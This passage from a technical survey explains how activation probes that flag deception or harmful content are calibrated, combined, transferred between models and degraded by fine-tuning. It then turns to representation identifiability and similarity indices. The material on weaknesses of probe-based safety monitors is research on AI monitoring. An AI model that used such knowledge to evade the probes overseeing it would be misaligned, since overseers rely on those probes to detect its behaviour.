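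Calibration also depends on how common the positive cases are. Suppose an alarm catches 90 percent of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. If half of all exchanges are harmful, about 99 percent of alarms are correct, but if one in a thousand is harmful, only about 8 percent of alarms are correct. The AUROC could be the same in both cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on equal numbers of true and false statements. This is sensible for learning to tell them apart, but a probability fitted to such data would be far too high wherever lies are rare.

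The usual default is to raise the alarm when the estimated probability exceeds one half. At this threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 59 to 81 percent of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, but also 29 to 42 percent of the harmless prompts that sound dangerous. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study of lie detection, reports the share of lies caught at the same default, but treats AUROC as its main measure and leaves the trade-off with false alarms to future work. That is reasonable for a study of what activations contain, but a developer can't work out from its results how often the alarm would go off.

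Adding the scores of two probes also requires more than order:

| | Probe A | Probe B | Sum | Probe B cubed | New sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First item | 1 | 3 | 4 | 27 | 28 |
| Second item | 3 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 |

The second item has the higher sum before the cubing, 5 to 4, and the first has the higher sum afterwards, 28 to 11, although each probe still ranks the two items as it did before. A change of unit can also reverse the order, since tripling B's original scores gives sums of 10 for the first item and 9 for the second. Knowing each probe's scores up to a positive affine map is therefore not enough to determine which item has the higher sum. Adding a constant to each probe's scores, or multiplying both probes' scores by the same positive number, preserves the order, but multiplying them by different positive numbers can change it.

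Deployed systems add scores together. According to United Nations University's *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent*, Anthropic's system gives 55 percent of the weight to the probe and 45 percent to the external classifier. The effect of these weights depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose the probe gives one exchange a 0.999 probability of being harmful and the classifier gives it 0.1, while both give another exchange 0.7. The weighted averages are about 0.59 and 0.70, so the second exchange ranks higher. Many systems instead use log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which increases with the probability *p*. On that scale the weighted averages are about 2.8 and 0.85, so the first exchange ranks higher.

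Developers can avoid the problem by giving each probe its own threshold and raising the alarm if any probe crosses its threshold. Zhang and colleagues combined their three deception probes this way. Each probe's scores can go through a different increasing map without changing the alarms, as long as the probe's threshold goes through the same map. Developers can also replace each score with its percentile among a fixed set of reference examples and add the percentiles. Increasing maps don't change the percentiles, but the sum depends on which reference examples are used.

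### Carrying a probe to another model

In some cases, there are theoretical reasons to expect the activations of two models to be related by an affine map. If they are, an engineer can run the same texts through both models, fit the map to the paired activations, and use it to transfer a probe from one model to the other without collecting new labels. If the map's input activations have 4,096 coordinates, determining the map requires 4,097 suitably varied pairs, even when the relationship is exactly affine.

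Transferring a probe to another model takes a different formula from transferring a steering vector. In the earlier example, where the map doubles the first coordinate and adds 3 to the second, the probe's weights change from (1, 1) to (½, 1). A steering vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), because it is a displacement and the shift doesn't affect it. Adding the steering vector then raises the probe's score by 2 in both models. Using (½, 1) as the steering vector in the second model would push in the wrong direction. The two formulas agree for a rotation, but not for affine maps in general.

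Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested both formulas on three models from different developers, with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They fitted maps between each pair of models on 12,800 neutral texts, then carried over probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and sentiment. The models' activations have different numbers of dimensions, so no invertible map connects them, and the researchers fitted a separate map each way. To carry a probe from model A to model B, they used the map from B to A, which converts B's activations into inputs for A's probe. For a steering vector, they used the map from A to B.

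The carried probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probes. The carried steering vectors kept 44 to 93 percent of the effect of the target's own vectors, and did worse than the corresponding probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. The maps explained only 13 to 47 percent of the variation in activations on the truthfulness and sentiment texts. A map that misses most of this variation can still preserve most of a probe's performance, because the probe uses only one direction in the activations.

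The figure of 85 percent depends on the scale, however. If the target's own probe has an AUROC of 0.97, a carried probe that keeps 85 percent of the part above 0.5 has an AUROC of about 0.90. If we assume bell-shaped distributions and convert both AUROCs to *d′*, the distance between the average scores of positives and negatives in units of their spread, the carried probe keeps only about 68 percent. On this scale, Sadeghi and Becker found that their probes kept 65 to 79 percent and beat the steering vectors in 9 of the 12 comparisons. The probes therefore still have an advantage, but it is less clear than on the AUROC scale.

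Transfer within a model family gives similar results. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) transferred probes from a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million. Averaged over eight classification datasets, the transferred probes were about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model. They also transferred steering vectors between two Gemma models. These vectors change the language of a response, and after transfer they worked well for some languages and poorly for others. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) describes a variant that needs no paired texts because it fits the map between models to the vectors they use to choose output tokens. Steering vectors transferred this way from small Llama models to a larger one mostly had similar effects to the originals.

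### Reusing a probe after the model changes

When a developer updates a model, the old probe often still runs because the new activations have the same number of coordinates. Tsatsos took probes trained on four base models and applied them unchanged to versions fine-tuned for chat or on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. A probe's score depends only on the activation's component along the probe's weights, so a rotation into other directions may not affect it.

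*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found much more damage. Duan froze probes for four safety-related properties and updated two models in twelve ways. Compressing the weights to lower precision reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9 percent of cases, but light fine-tuning did so in 43 to 54 percent. The share of cases with such a drop varied by property, from 57 percent for detecting private information to 8 percent for a probe trained on XSTest. That probe, Duan's most stable, used the same prompts as Tsatsos's, and the two studies agree fairly well where they overlap.

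How well a probe transfers also depends on where it reads the activations. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes for a text's authorship transferred between base and post-trained models with little loss when they read the text itself, but only partially at the position where the model forms its answer. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), probes for harmful behaviour beat chance in all 30 pairings of fine-tuned models and did best in the middle layers.

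In most of Duan's cases, the information was still in the activations but was represented differently. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost performance. Duan also kept the original probe and used unlabelled prompts to fit a map from the new activations back to the old ones. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it. For private information, the AUROC returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Maps fitted to shuffled pairs failed, so the old and new activations in each pair had to come from the same prompt.

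Duan counted a probe as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUROC or rose above 0.70, which is a lenient standard for an alarm. Across all the updates, the harmfulness probe's AUROC fell by a median of only 0.024, but the share of harmful prompts it caught at a 1 percent false-alarm rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points. Duan also concluded that no case needed its scores recalibrated, but the test could not have detected such a need, because recalibration normally applies an increasing function, which doesn't change AUROC.

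In Tsatsos's tests on OR-Bench, the AUROC of the unchanged probes moved by at most 0.042 when the reasoning versions replaced the base models. At the default threshold, however, the probes flagged 38–68 percent of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts, up from 29–42 percent. These results suggest that a team reusing a probe in this way should measure its false alarms on the new model before keeping the old threshold.

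## What identical outputs reveal about a model's representations

Engineers who use an affine map to move a probe from one model to another assume that such a map relates the two models' activations. A theorem supports this assumption for the last layer of a language model. If two models give the same next-token probabilities for every text, then under fairly mild conditions their final activations differ only by an invertible linear map. The theorem is of limited use for safety work because the outputs of real models are never exactly equal and most probes read earlier layers.

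The last step of a language model is simple. The network turns the text so far, *x*, into a final activation *f*(*x*). It also stores a vector *g*(*y*) for each token *y*, a token being a word or a piece of one. The dot product of the two vectors is the token's score, or *logit*, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(f(x)^\top g(y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(f(x)^\top g(y'))}.$$

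Now multiply every final activation by an invertible matrix $A$ and every token vector by the inverse transpose of $A$. The new logits are

$$(A f(x))^\top (A^{-\top} g(y)) = f(x)^\top A^\top A^{-\top} g(y) = f(x)^\top g(y),$$

so no output changes on any text. This is the same compensation that rewrites a probe after a change of activations, with the token vectors in place of the probe's weights.

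The geometry of a model's activations can change a lot while its outputs stay the same. Let $A$ = diag(2, ½), which doubles the first coordinate and halves the second. Two texts with final activations (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal. Applying $A$ moves them to (2, ½) and (2, −½), and their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 3.75/4.25, or about 0.88. Applying the inverse of $A$ to a token vector of (3, 1) gives (1.5, 2), and the token's logits on the two texts are still 4 and 2.

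Nearest neighbours can change too. A third text at (0, 1) moves to (0, ½). The first text was at distance 1 from the third and 2 from the second, and is now at distance 2 from the third and 1 from the second. A researcher who concludes from orthogonal final activations that a model treats two texts as unrelated is therefore reporting something that the outputs do not determine.

### Why only a linear map remains

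Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, prove the converse. Take two models whose final activations have the same number of dimensions, *M*, and whose outputs are equal. For any text *x* and any tokens *a* and *b*, the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities is the same in both models. The denominator of the softmax cancels in this ratio, so taking logarithms gives

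$$(g(a) - g(b))^\top f(x) = (g'(a) - g'(b))^\top f'(x).$$

Choose *M* such pairs of tokens and make the differences between their vectors the columns of two square matrices, $L$ for the first model and $L'$ for the second. Then $L^\top f(x) = L'^\top f'(x)$. If both matrices are invertible,

$$f'(x) = A f(x), \qquad A = (L'^\top)^{-1} L^\top.$$

The matrix $A$ depends only on the token vectors, so the same $A$ works for every text. A similar argument shows that the differences between token vectors change by the inverse transpose of $A$. Adding the same vector to every token vector also leaves the outputs unchanged, because it shifts all the logits by the same amount and the softmax cancels the shift.

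The proof also shows that each model's final activation is an invertible linear function of $L^\top f(x)$, a list of *M* log-ratios of probabilities that anyone with the full output distribution can compute. A linear probe for lying that reads the last layer is therefore a weighted sum of log-probabilities plus a constant, so it can't detect anything about a text that isn't already in the full next-token distribution.

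Some models add a separate bias to each token's logit. Roeder and colleagues cover this case by appending a constant 1 to the final activation. A linear map on the longer vector then amounts to an affine map on the original one.

The *diversity condition* requires the matrices to be invertible. This means that the differences between token vectors must span the whole space, which takes at least *M* + 1 tokens. Later versions of the theorem also require the final activations to span the space. Roeder and colleagues consider the diversity condition mild because randomly chosen token vectors satisfy it with probability one. Language models have plenty of tokens. The smallest GPT-2, for example, has 768 dimensions and a vocabulary of about 50,000.

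### Directions that no token reads

An image classifier with 10 classes and 512 dimensions can't meet the condition, since 10 class vectors have at most 9 independent differences. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of a model that fails it, in which three tokens have the vectors (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Because these vectors share a first coordinate, the first coordinate of a text's activation adds the same amount to every logit and cancels. Changing that coordinate in any way therefore leaves the outputs the same. The paper changes it with a cosine wave, and no linear map connects the old activations to the new ones.

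Suppose the first coordinate of a model's representation records whether a statement is true. A linear probe can then detect truth perfectly. If a second model has a zero in that coordinate but gives exactly the same outputs, a probe may be unable to detect truth in it.

Marconato and colleagues replace linear equivalence with *extended linear equivalence*, which ignores such unread directions. They take the space that the final activations span and the space that the token differences span, and keep only the part of each that can affect the dot product. Call this the effective part. Two models have equal outputs if and only if their effective parts have the same number of dimensions and invertible linear maps connect them:

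$$P f(x) = M \tilde{P} \tilde{f}(x).$$

Here $P$ and $\tilde{P}$ project each model's activations onto its effective part, and the matrix $M$ maps one part invertibly onto the other. A matching equation holds for the token differences. Outside the effective part, the activations can differ in any way.

The outputs alone determine the number of effective dimensions, which is 1 in the three-token example. Unlike the earlier theorem, the result also covers two models with different numbers of dimensions, but they must still share a vocabulary. Marconato and colleagues expect a version to hold for the tokens that two vocabularies share, but they haven't proved it.

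### Linear properties that hold in all such models or in none

Researchers keep finding the same linear patterns in different language models. One possible reason is that the outputs force them: if one model has the pattern, every model with the same outputs must have it too. Marconato and colleagues prove this for a property called *relational linearity*. Take a text *s*, such as "All roads lead to Rome", and a question *q*, such as "What is the written language?". A model represents the question linearly if some matrix $A_q$ and vector $a_q$ satisfy

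$$f(s, q) = A_q f(s) + a_q$$

for every text *s*, at least in the directions that matter for the possible answers. One can then work out how the model would answer the question from its activation on the text alone.

When the diversity condition holds, the proof takes one line. If $f' = Bf$ with $B$ invertible, then

$$f'(s, q) = B A_q B^{-1} f'(s) + B a_q,$$

so the second model has the property as well, with a different matrix. When the condition fails, the result needs two further assumptions: the directions that matter for the answers must lie in the effective part of the token vectors, and the directions that $A_q$ reads must lie in the effective part of the activations. Otherwise the property could depend on coordinates that the outputs leave free.

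Parallel differences are another familiar pattern, such as *g*("easy") − *g*("easiest") pointing the same way as *g*("lucky") − *g*("luckiest"). In the outputs, this means that the log-ratio of the first two tokens' probabilities is a fixed multiple of the log-ratio of the other two on every text. But the outputs guarantee that the differences are parallel only within the effective part.

| Property of the last layer | Equal outputs, diversity condition and equal dimension | Equal outputs only |
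| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of effective dimensions | shared | shared |
| Some linear probe reads a given property | shared | shared if the probe uses only the effective part |
| Relational linearity for a question | shared | shared under the two further assumptions |
| Two token differences are parallel | shared | shared within the effective part |
| Angles, lengths and nearest neighbours | can differ | can differ |

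The theorem doesn't fully explain why the patterns are so common. Marconato and colleagues point out that researchers often see parallel differences in plots of the directions of greatest variation. Large distortions in the unread directions would dominate such plots and hide the pattern. So either trained models satisfy the diversity condition, or something in the architecture or training keeps the distortions small, and neither follows from equal outputs alone.

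The theorem also doesn't show that any particular model has the property. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, tested two models by training linear probes on their activations from texts alone. The probes had to predict the probabilities that the model gave to the possible answers when it also received a question about the text. The mismatch was measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal. For a question about a sentence's tense, the mismatch in the last layer was about 0.02 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.23 for Gemma-2-2B. This difference is compatible with the theorem because the two models don't have the same outputs.

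The probes in this experiment predict the model's answer, whether or not it is right. Llama was poor at recognising subjective statements, yet probes on its middle layers could roughly predict its wrong answers. The results also varied with the wording of the question, so a good fit for one wording doesn't show that a model represents a concept linearly under every wording.

### Nearly equal outputs

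Training would produce exactly equal outputs only with unlimited data, perfect optimisation and models large enough to match the data exactly. Even then there is an obstacle, because a softmax never gives a token zero probability, while some sequences may never occur in real text. The theorem is therefore useful in practice only if nearly equal outputs imply nearly linear relationships. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that they need not if one measures closeness by KL divergence,

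$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p') = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{p'(y)},$$

averaged over texts. Their construction gives all token vectors the same length and points each text's activation towards its most likely token. A second model then permutes the token vectors and moves the texts along with them.

An example with four tokens in two dimensions shows how this works. The first model represents "cat", "car", "bus" and "dog" as vectors of length 10 pointing north, east, south and west. Each text's activation has length 1 and points at the correct token. The second model swaps the vectors for "cat" and "car", along with the activations of their texts. Both models give the correct token a probability above 0.9999, but they differ on the unlikely tokens. On a text whose next word is "cat", the first model makes "dog" about 22,000 times as likely as "bus", and the second reverses that ratio. KL divergence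 weights each difference in log probability by the token's probability in the first model, which is tiny for the unlikely tokens, so the total is only about 0.0005.

The representations, however, are quite different. In the first model, "cat" and "dog" are neighbours, and a straight line separates the animal texts from the vehicle texts. In the second, the two animals are opposite each other, and so are the two vehicles. The animals therefore have the same average position as the vehicles, so no linear probe can separate the two groups.

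Lengthening the token vectors brings the KL divergence as close to zero as one likes without changing the activations. In a numerical example, Nielsen and colleagues increased the length from 3 to 18, and the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, a similarity index that equals 1 when an invertible linear map connects two representations, stayed at or below 0.001. Nielsen and colleagues note that language models may be susceptible to this problem because often only a few next tokens are plausible.

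Their experiment with trained networks is weaker evidence. They trained image classifiers with two-dimensional final activations on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one network, the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another they lay between the cars and the horses. The mean canonical correlation between the two networks' representations was 0.55, although their test losses were almost the same (1.19 and 1.18). But the KL divergence between the networks was about 1.1, so their outputs were far from equal. The pair shows that equally good models can have dissimilar representations, which is less surprising than the theorem.

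### Distances that do give a guarantee

A useful distance has to count disagreements about unlikely tokens. Nielsen and colleagues propose one based on log-probabilities. They divide each token's log-probability by a measure of how much it varies across texts, subtract the same quantity for the other model, and calculate how much the difference varies. The distance is the largest such variation over the tokens or, if greater, the largest of some matching terms for texts. If the distance is at most *ε*, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2*Mε*, on a scale from 0 to 1.

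This guarantee is hard to use for large models. In two dimensions, the bound excludes nothing unless *ε* is below 0.25, and the distance between the two CIFAR-10 networks was about 1.55. With 4,096 dimensions, *ε* would have to be below about 0.00012.

In a follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use a simpler distance. They shift each model's logits so that they average zero on every text, and take the root mean square length of the difference between the two lists of logits. In the four-token example, two logits differ by 10 on every text, so this distance is about 14 even though the KL divergence is 0.0005. The guarantee is

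$$\text{mean canonical correlation} \ge 1 - \frac{d^2}{m\mu},$$

where *d* is the logit distance, *m* the number of dimensions and *μ* the variance of the logits in the least variable of the *m* directions they occupy. A small distance therefore guarantees less when some direction barely affects the logits.

KL divergence can limit the logit distance if every token's probability is at least some minimum *τ*. The squared logit distance is then at most 4(log *τ*)²/*τ* times the KL divergence. With 50,000 tokens, *τ* can't exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. For this bound to guarantee a squared logit distance below 1, the KL divergence would have to be below about 4 × 10⁻⁸.

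The choice of distance matters for distillation, in which developers train a student model to imitate a teacher's outputs. The follow-up paper tested this on bird images labelled with both a class and an attribute, such as crest colour. Linear probes on the teacher's final activations identified the attribute with 92 percent accuracy. Students trained to minimise KL divergence matched the teacher on class labels, with 93 percent accuracy against the teacher's 91, but probes on these students identified the attribute only 6 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for guessing. Probes on students trained to match the logits identified it 72 to 75 percent of the time.

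Poor optimisation, rather than KL divergence itself, may explain part of this result. The students that matched logits also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence than the students trained on it directly. The experiments did not include language models.

Representations in trained language models seem to be more alike than in the worst case. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found much stronger linear correlations between their last layers than between earlier ones. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) fitted maps between two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M. The best linear map left an average error of 13 percent of the diameter of the set of activations, and the best rotation with uniform rescaling left 15 percent. Even the 13 percent error is too large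 for the two copies to count as linearly equivalent, but the rotation did almost as well as the general linear map, which suggests that training had determined much of the geometry that equal outputs would leave undetermined.

### Middle layers

The proof of linear identifiability works because only a dot product separates the last layer from the logits. A middle layer has further nonlinear layers between it and the logits. Let *h*(*x*) be a middle activation and *r* the computation that turns it into the final one, so that *f*(*x*) = *r*(*h*(*x*)). If we replace *h* with *φ*(*h*), where *φ* is any invertible function, and the later layers undo *φ* before applying *r*, the outputs stay the same. If the later layers could compute any function, equal outputs would not rule out any invertible map between two models' middle activations, including maps that make a property impossible to read with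 a linear probe.

One model's middle layer could also contain information that the other never computes, as long as later layers discard it. A real transformer can't undo every *φ*, because its layers have a fixed form. Some exact symmetries remain, such as those of the queries and keys inside attention. The theorem about the last layer doesn't rely on these limits of the architecture, which are a separate source of evidence.

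Nelson and colleagues obtain a result for middle layers by adding an assumption about the later ones. Suppose that these layers change small distances by a factor of at most 1 + *L*, whether by stretching or shrinking them. If two models have the same outputs and *L* is zero, the distances in their middle layers must also agree, so the layers can differ only by a rotation, reflection or shift. For larger *L*, the remaining error is at most a constant times

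$$\sqrt{2L + L^2}.$$

Even a distortion of 1 percent makes this factor 0.14, so the guarantee weakens quickly.

Nelson and colleagues call the assumption mild but acknowledge that it is difficult to test. They note that several common training techniques push networks towards preserving distances. The assumption still looks strong for language models. Two texts can differ in content that barely affects the next token. If a middle layer records that difference, later layers may shrink it almost to nothing. A probe for deception or private information may depend on this kind of content.

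Similar outputs can also determine how much each input token influences the output. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) proves that two models with similar logits must also have similar token influences. The proof assumes that influence varies smoothly, that it fades with distance in the text and that the next token depends enough on the one just before it. The result is about how inputs affect outputs, so it can hold for two models that store the same information quite differently in their middle layers.

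## Similarity indices and whether models converge

Two models with identical outputs can still have very different middle layers, so finding out whether those layers are alike requires comparing their activations. Researchers usually run the same inputs through both models and compute a similarity index, a number that summarises how well the two sets of activations match. Each index is unaffected by certain transformations of the activations. These transformations vary between indices, so two indices can give completely different results for the same pair of models.

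### Five indices and what they ignore

Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations of two models on the same *n* inputs, with one row per input and one column per neuron, and shift every column so that it averages zero. *Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the columns of $X$ and a weighted sum of the columns of $Y$ that correlate as strongly as possible. It then repeats the search for sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. A common summary is the mean squared correlation,

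$$R^2_{\text{CCA}} = \frac{\|Q_Y^\top Q_X\|_F^2}{p},$$

where the columns of $Q_X$ and $Q_Y$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the columns of $X$ and $Y$, *p* is the number of columns in the narrower matrix, and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of squared entries.

*Linear centred kernel alignment* (CKA) starts from pairs of inputs. It takes the dot product of every two rows within each model, which gives one table per model, and computes the cosine between the two tables. This simplifies to

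$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

*Procrustes distance* rescales both matrices to a total size of 1, rotates one to fit the other as closely as possible, and measures the remaining gap:

$$d = \min_{Q} \|\hat{X} - \hat{Y} Q\|_F, \qquad Q \text{ a rotation or reflection}.$$

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, lists the distances between all pairs of inputs in each model and correlates the two lists, often by rank. Finally, the *mutual nearest neighbours* index asks how many of an input's *k* nearest neighbours in one model are also among its *k* nearest in the other:

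$$\text{mKNN} = \frac{o_1 + o_2 + \dots + o_n}{nk},$$

where $o_i$ is the number of neighbours that the two models' lists for input *i* have in common.

Suppose one model places four inputs at the corners of a rectangle, (±1, ±2), and a second model multiplies the first coordinate by 4, giving (±4, ±2).

| Index | Transformations it ignores | Value in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CCA | invertible affine maps | 1 |
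| Linear CKA | similarity transformations | 0.47 |
| Procrustes distance | similarity transformations | 0.63 (0 is a perfect match) |
| RSA, by rank of Euclidean distance | similarity transformations, and any increasing map of the distances | 0.5 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, *k* = 1 | the same, with a separate increasing map allowed for each input | 0 |

CCA gives a perfect score because it is unaffected by invertible linear maps, such as stretching an axis. The neighbour index gives zero because the stretch changes every input's nearest neighbour from the one at the other end of the rectangle's horizontal side to the one at the other end of its vertical side. The claim "These models represent the four inputs alike" is therefore true by CCA and false by the neighbour index, and further measurement of the activations would not resolve the disagreement.

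### The case against CCA

In the late 2010s, researchers often compared networks with CCA or its variants. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) argued that this was a mistake and made CKA popular. Its main theorem concerns any index that is unchanged by invertible linear maps. Suppose a representation has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, and the activations of the *n* inputs are linearly independent. An invertible matrix can then move them to any other *n* linearly independent positions. The index must therefore give all these representations the same score when each is compared with the same other representation. The same freedom allowed Cacioli's probe, with its 4,096 weights, to fit any targets on 26 numbers.

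Collecting more inputs than neurons avoids the problem. This is hard for some image networks, where some layers have more neurons than the training set has images, but easy for most language models.

The other argument is that separately trained networks tend to share their dominant directions, the ones along which activations vary most, so an index that ignores scale misses something the networks have in common. Kornblith and colleagues show that linear CKA resembles CCA with each direction weighted by how much the activations vary along it. CCA counts a direction with almost no variation as much as the dominant one. Mutual information is even more extreme because it ignores every invertible map, so it is the same between any two layers of a network whose layers are all invertible.

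To test the indices, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different random starting weights. For each layer in one copy, they used each index to find the most similar layer in another copy, then checked whether it was in the same position. The match was correct 99.3 percent of the time with linear CKA, 45.4 percent with linear regression, and 10.6 and 1.4 percent with two versions of CCA. Guessing would be correct about 10 percent of the time.

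This is strong evidence that CKA is better at matching layers in that kind of network. But on Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, every index passed the test, and the mean squared version of CCA did slightly better than most. The test also assumes that layers in the same position should be the most similar. That is reasonable for copies of one network, but the test doesn't establish which index to use to decide whether a probe will transfer.

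If outputs do not determine scale, something in training must make it consistent. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input with one matrix and reconstructs it with another. As in the last layer of a language model, the data determine the compressed representation only up to an invertible linear map. Under plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of separately trained copies reached a CKA of 0.99, regardless of the number of training examples. With weight decay, which penalises large weights, the copies agreed reliably when trained on about 4,000 or more examples. Several of the theory's predictions failed in more realistic image networks, so the mechanism there is less clear.

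### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim based on similarity indices, that AI models are converging. It argues that larger vision and language models "measure distance between datapoints in a more and more alike way". It suggests that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which it compares to Plato's ideal forms.

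Their main test used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. A vision model processed the images and a language model processed the captions. They then checked whether images that were close together in the vision model had captions that were close together in the language model. The overlap between each item's ten nearest neighbours in the two models increased with the ability of the language model. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that CKA showed only a weak trend.

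*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming". A lot of evidence does show that models agree more than chance would predict, but the convergence hypothesis is a much stronger claim, and three papers from 2026 disagree about how much of it holds up under better tests.

### Chance scores and calibration

Two unrelated representations rarely score exactly zero. When similarity is measured by shared neighbours, each neighbour in the first model's list has a *k*/(*n* − 1) chance of also being in an unrelated model's list, because that list contains *k* of the *n* − 1 possible neighbours. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, this is 10/1,023, or about 0.0098. Koepke and colleagues measured an overlap of 0.135 between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA 3B. This is about 14 times the chance level, but it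 means the two models share on average only 1.35 of an input's ten neighbours.

The chance level for CKA depends on the models. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that it grows roughly in proportion to the width of the representation divided by the number of inputs. Shi and colleagues give the exact average over random pairings,

$$\frac{\sqrt{r_X r_Y}}{n-1},$$

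where $r_X$ and $r_Y$ are the effective numbers of directions along which the activations vary. With 1,024 inputs and variation spread evenly over 100 directions in each model, unrelated representations would have a CKA of about 0.10. With 500 directions, it would be about 0.49. A wider model can therefore look more similar to everything.

Searching for the best-matching layers can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. A 12-layer model and a 32-layer model give 384 comparisons, and the highest of 384 chance scores is usually well above the average. Since capable models tend to be wider and deeper, raw scores could rise with capability even if their representations did not converge.

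Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They pair the images with the wrong captions, repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best layer, and do this many times. The 95th percentile of the results, counting the real one, serves as a threshold *τ*. For an index with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right).$$

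This can change how model pairs rank because each pair has its own threshold. A small pair with a raw score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.25 gets 0.20, while a large pair with a raw score of 0.45 and a threshold of 0.35 gets about 0.15.

Gröger and colleagues applied the method to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the same 1,024 captioned images. After calibration, the correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, but stayed near 0.85 for mutual neighbours. A version of CKA that uses only short distances showed no alignment after calibration. They conclude that models are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours are, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

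The correction was needed, but a correlation of 0.45 is not zero, and the method may remove too much. Shi and colleagues found that the layer pair with the highest chance score sets the threshold, even when a different pair is the best real match. If one very high-dimensional layer raises the threshold faster than the real match improves, a real trend can disappear. In the LLaMA-1 family, calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85, while in the Pythia family it changed only from 0.93 to 0.89. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, the calibrated CKA trend kept its direction in all four families they tested. Two of those families had only three model sizes, so these results only give a reason to leave open whether global convergence is real.

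How the activations are prepared also matters. Huh and colleagues capped extreme activation values and then rescaled each activation to length 1. With this procedure, the correlation between model size and neighbour overlap in the middle layers of the BLOOMZ models was 0.84. When Shi and colleagues rescaled without capping, it was −0.92. This is only one model family at one depth, but it shows that even the neighbour trend is less secure than the calibrated results suggest.

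### Neighbours, spanning trees and distances

The mutual-neighbour index is local and uses only the identity of the neighbours, whereas CKA is global and uses the sizes of the dot products. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that, since the indices differ in both respects, Gröger and colleagues couldn't tell whether CKA lost its trend because it is global or because it depends on sizes.

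To separate the two, they used a global index that ignores sizes. It is based on the *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. For *n* inputs the tree has *n* − 1 links, and the index is the share of links that appear in both models' trees. On the same 204 pairs, with the same calibration, tree overlap generally rose with model capability, as neighbour overlap did. The two indices had a rank correlation of 0.968.

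You and colleagues then required distances to agree as well. They multiplied each shared link or neighbour by a weight,

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde{D}_X - \log \tilde{D}_Y|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\tilde{D}_X$ and $\tilde{D}_Y$ are the two models' distances, each divided by a typical large distance in that model, and *τ*, here a tolerance, sets how strict the comparison is. At *τ* = 0.1, a 10 percent difference in distance cuts the weight to about 0.39. At this setting the neighbour index kept 39 percent of its original value and the tree index 35 percent. At *τ* = 0.01, where even a 1 percent difference cuts the weight to 0.37, both kept less than 6 percent.

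A stricter requirement is bound to lower the scores, as You and colleagues acknowledge. The better evidence is that the upward trend with model size also flattened, for both neighbours and trees.

Both papers find that agreement about neighbours increases with capability and that agreement about distances is much weaker, but they disagree about why the global indices lose their trend. Gröger et al. conclude that convergence is local, while You et al. conclude that it is both local and global but limited to which inputs are related.

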